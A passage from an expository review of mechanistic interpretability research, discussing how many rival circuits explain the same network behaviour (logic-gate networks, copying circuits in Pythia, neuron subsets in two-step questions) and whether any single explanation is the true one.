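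The number of competing explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, though not beyond four gates. In a larger classifier that told the digit 0 from the digit 1, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

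Some of these totals overstate the disagreement. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit creates another perfect circuit, and some of the 85 may differ only in this way. But double counting can't explain how two different algorithms both passed the intervention test.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but repeated searches can show whether there are several. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed the Pythia experiment for this purpose. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data and used a mixture as a control. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC on three sets of prompts in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits.

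At first, the models seemed to have separate circuits for rare and common words. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the larger models tended to have more edges that appeared for only one band.

To find out what those edges do, the researchers added them to the core edges that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, the edges from one band raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped activation at least 94 per cent of the time.

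Circuits from the same band were just as interchangeable. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three searches, but each circuit did about as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own.

The same tests can detect a real difference. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. The Pythia tests could still have missed differences between token positions or between features inside one component. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words got 92 per cent right on the more common words, but circuits from the common words got only 72 per cent right on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words had more edges.

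The 75 circuits differed mostly in other attention edges, while the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying were almost always in the shared core. This is evidence for one copying mechanism rather than 75 different algorithms, though the search can't determine the mechanism's exact boundary.

Yavuz looked for alternatives among neurons. The second experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the correct answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer score higher than the correct answer on 28 of 32 questions. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had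 this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. On many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Among the questions on which the full group worked, this happened on 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B.

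These separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, but simple arithmetic predicts a pattern like this. Suppose four neurons each reduce the lead by 1.1. If the lead is 2, any two of them are enough to change the answer, so the four can be split into two separate pairs that each change it. If the lead is 3, changing the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three out of four must overlap.

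The neurons' effects were roughly additive, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.90, so the separate subsets may be parts of one sum rather than different mechanisms. Activations from an unrelated question also reduced the lead by 85 to 92 per cent, so some of the effect was general disruption. An analyst who shows that 12 neurons can change an answer hasn't shown that the model needs all 12, or those 12 in particular.

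### Is there one true explanation?

On a realist view, a network runs one particular algorithm, and competing explanations remain only because analysts haven't yet tried the interventions that would rule them out. The "or" network fits this view well. The exclusive "or" network is evidence against it, at least for the interventions researchers now use, because two algorithms passed the same test perfectly. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is also evidence against it when alignment maps are unlimited. A realist can reply that the test was too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter one, in which an explanation must account for the whole network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. It is unknown whether this test would leave only one explanation.

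Another response is to report the whole set of equally good explanations. For the "or" network without interventions, the analyst would report that either node is enough. The practical problem is deciding when two explanations belong in the same set.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models without interpreting them, they make variants of each by changing only components outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If both models use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be about equally common. Their score is 1 when the outcomes are equally common and 0 when a model is always closer to its own variant.

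Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers they programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The score averaged 0.43 among four algorithms that sort the numbers, and 0.01 between those and two algorithms that count them. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. This is a promising way to group models, but it depends on knowing which components are outside the circuit, so any mistake in identifying the circuit also affects the score.

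*Dead Salmons* takes a more pragmatic position, in which an explanation is a simplified model of the network and its quality depends on the questions it has to answer. If $q$ is a question drawn from a stated distribution $\mu$, $q(N)$ is the network's answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, the expected error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(N), S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

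where $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. An analyst who only wants to predict the ordinary output of the "or" network can use $\{A\}$. One who plans to intervene on $B$ can't. The results on specificity fit this view too. A circuit of heads and MLP blocks can show which parts to remove to damage a task, but not which parts to remove to damage only that task.

The paper accepts the objection that analysts could choose questions that suit their favourite explanation, and asks them to state the questions openly so that readers can judge the choice. It still expects an explanation to do better on the trained network than on randomised ones.

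These positions conflict less than they seem. Once we fix the questions, it is a matter of fact which explanations answer them best, and a realist can hope that asking enough questions will rule out all but one. For now, the evidence favours reporting a set of circuits and the interventions they survived. The copying heads in Pythia show that circuits in such a set can share a mechanism, and this shared mechanism is the best candidate for the single explanation a realist is looking for.

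### What a causal model of a whole network would need

Each of these results concerns one narrow behaviour. A causal model of a whole network would have to cover every behaviour, which makes it harder to choose the units. Heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but they aren't specific to a task, so a model built from them wouldn't distinguish between tasks. Each MLP block that appears in all six of Llama's circuits, for example, would need a description that holds for all six tasks, and probably for thousands of others. Neurons are specific, but a model built from them wouldn't be compact because they don't recur across prompts.

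The model would also have to predict the effects of joint interventions, because the effect of a backup component or duplicate pathway may be visible only when others are removed. The edges of GPT-2 small allow more than $10^{9{,}780}$ possible circuits, so researchers can't test every combination. They would need either a proof that a manageable set of interventions rules out the rivals, or an estimate of how many rivals remain. *Dead Salmons* and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* both propose a probability distribution over circuits for this purpose, but the methods for computing one are still at an early stage.

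Finally, people can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once. A model accurate enough to predict the effect of every intervention might be nearly as hard to understand as the network, so it would have to come with simpler descriptions for particular purposes and a record of the questions on which each description fails.
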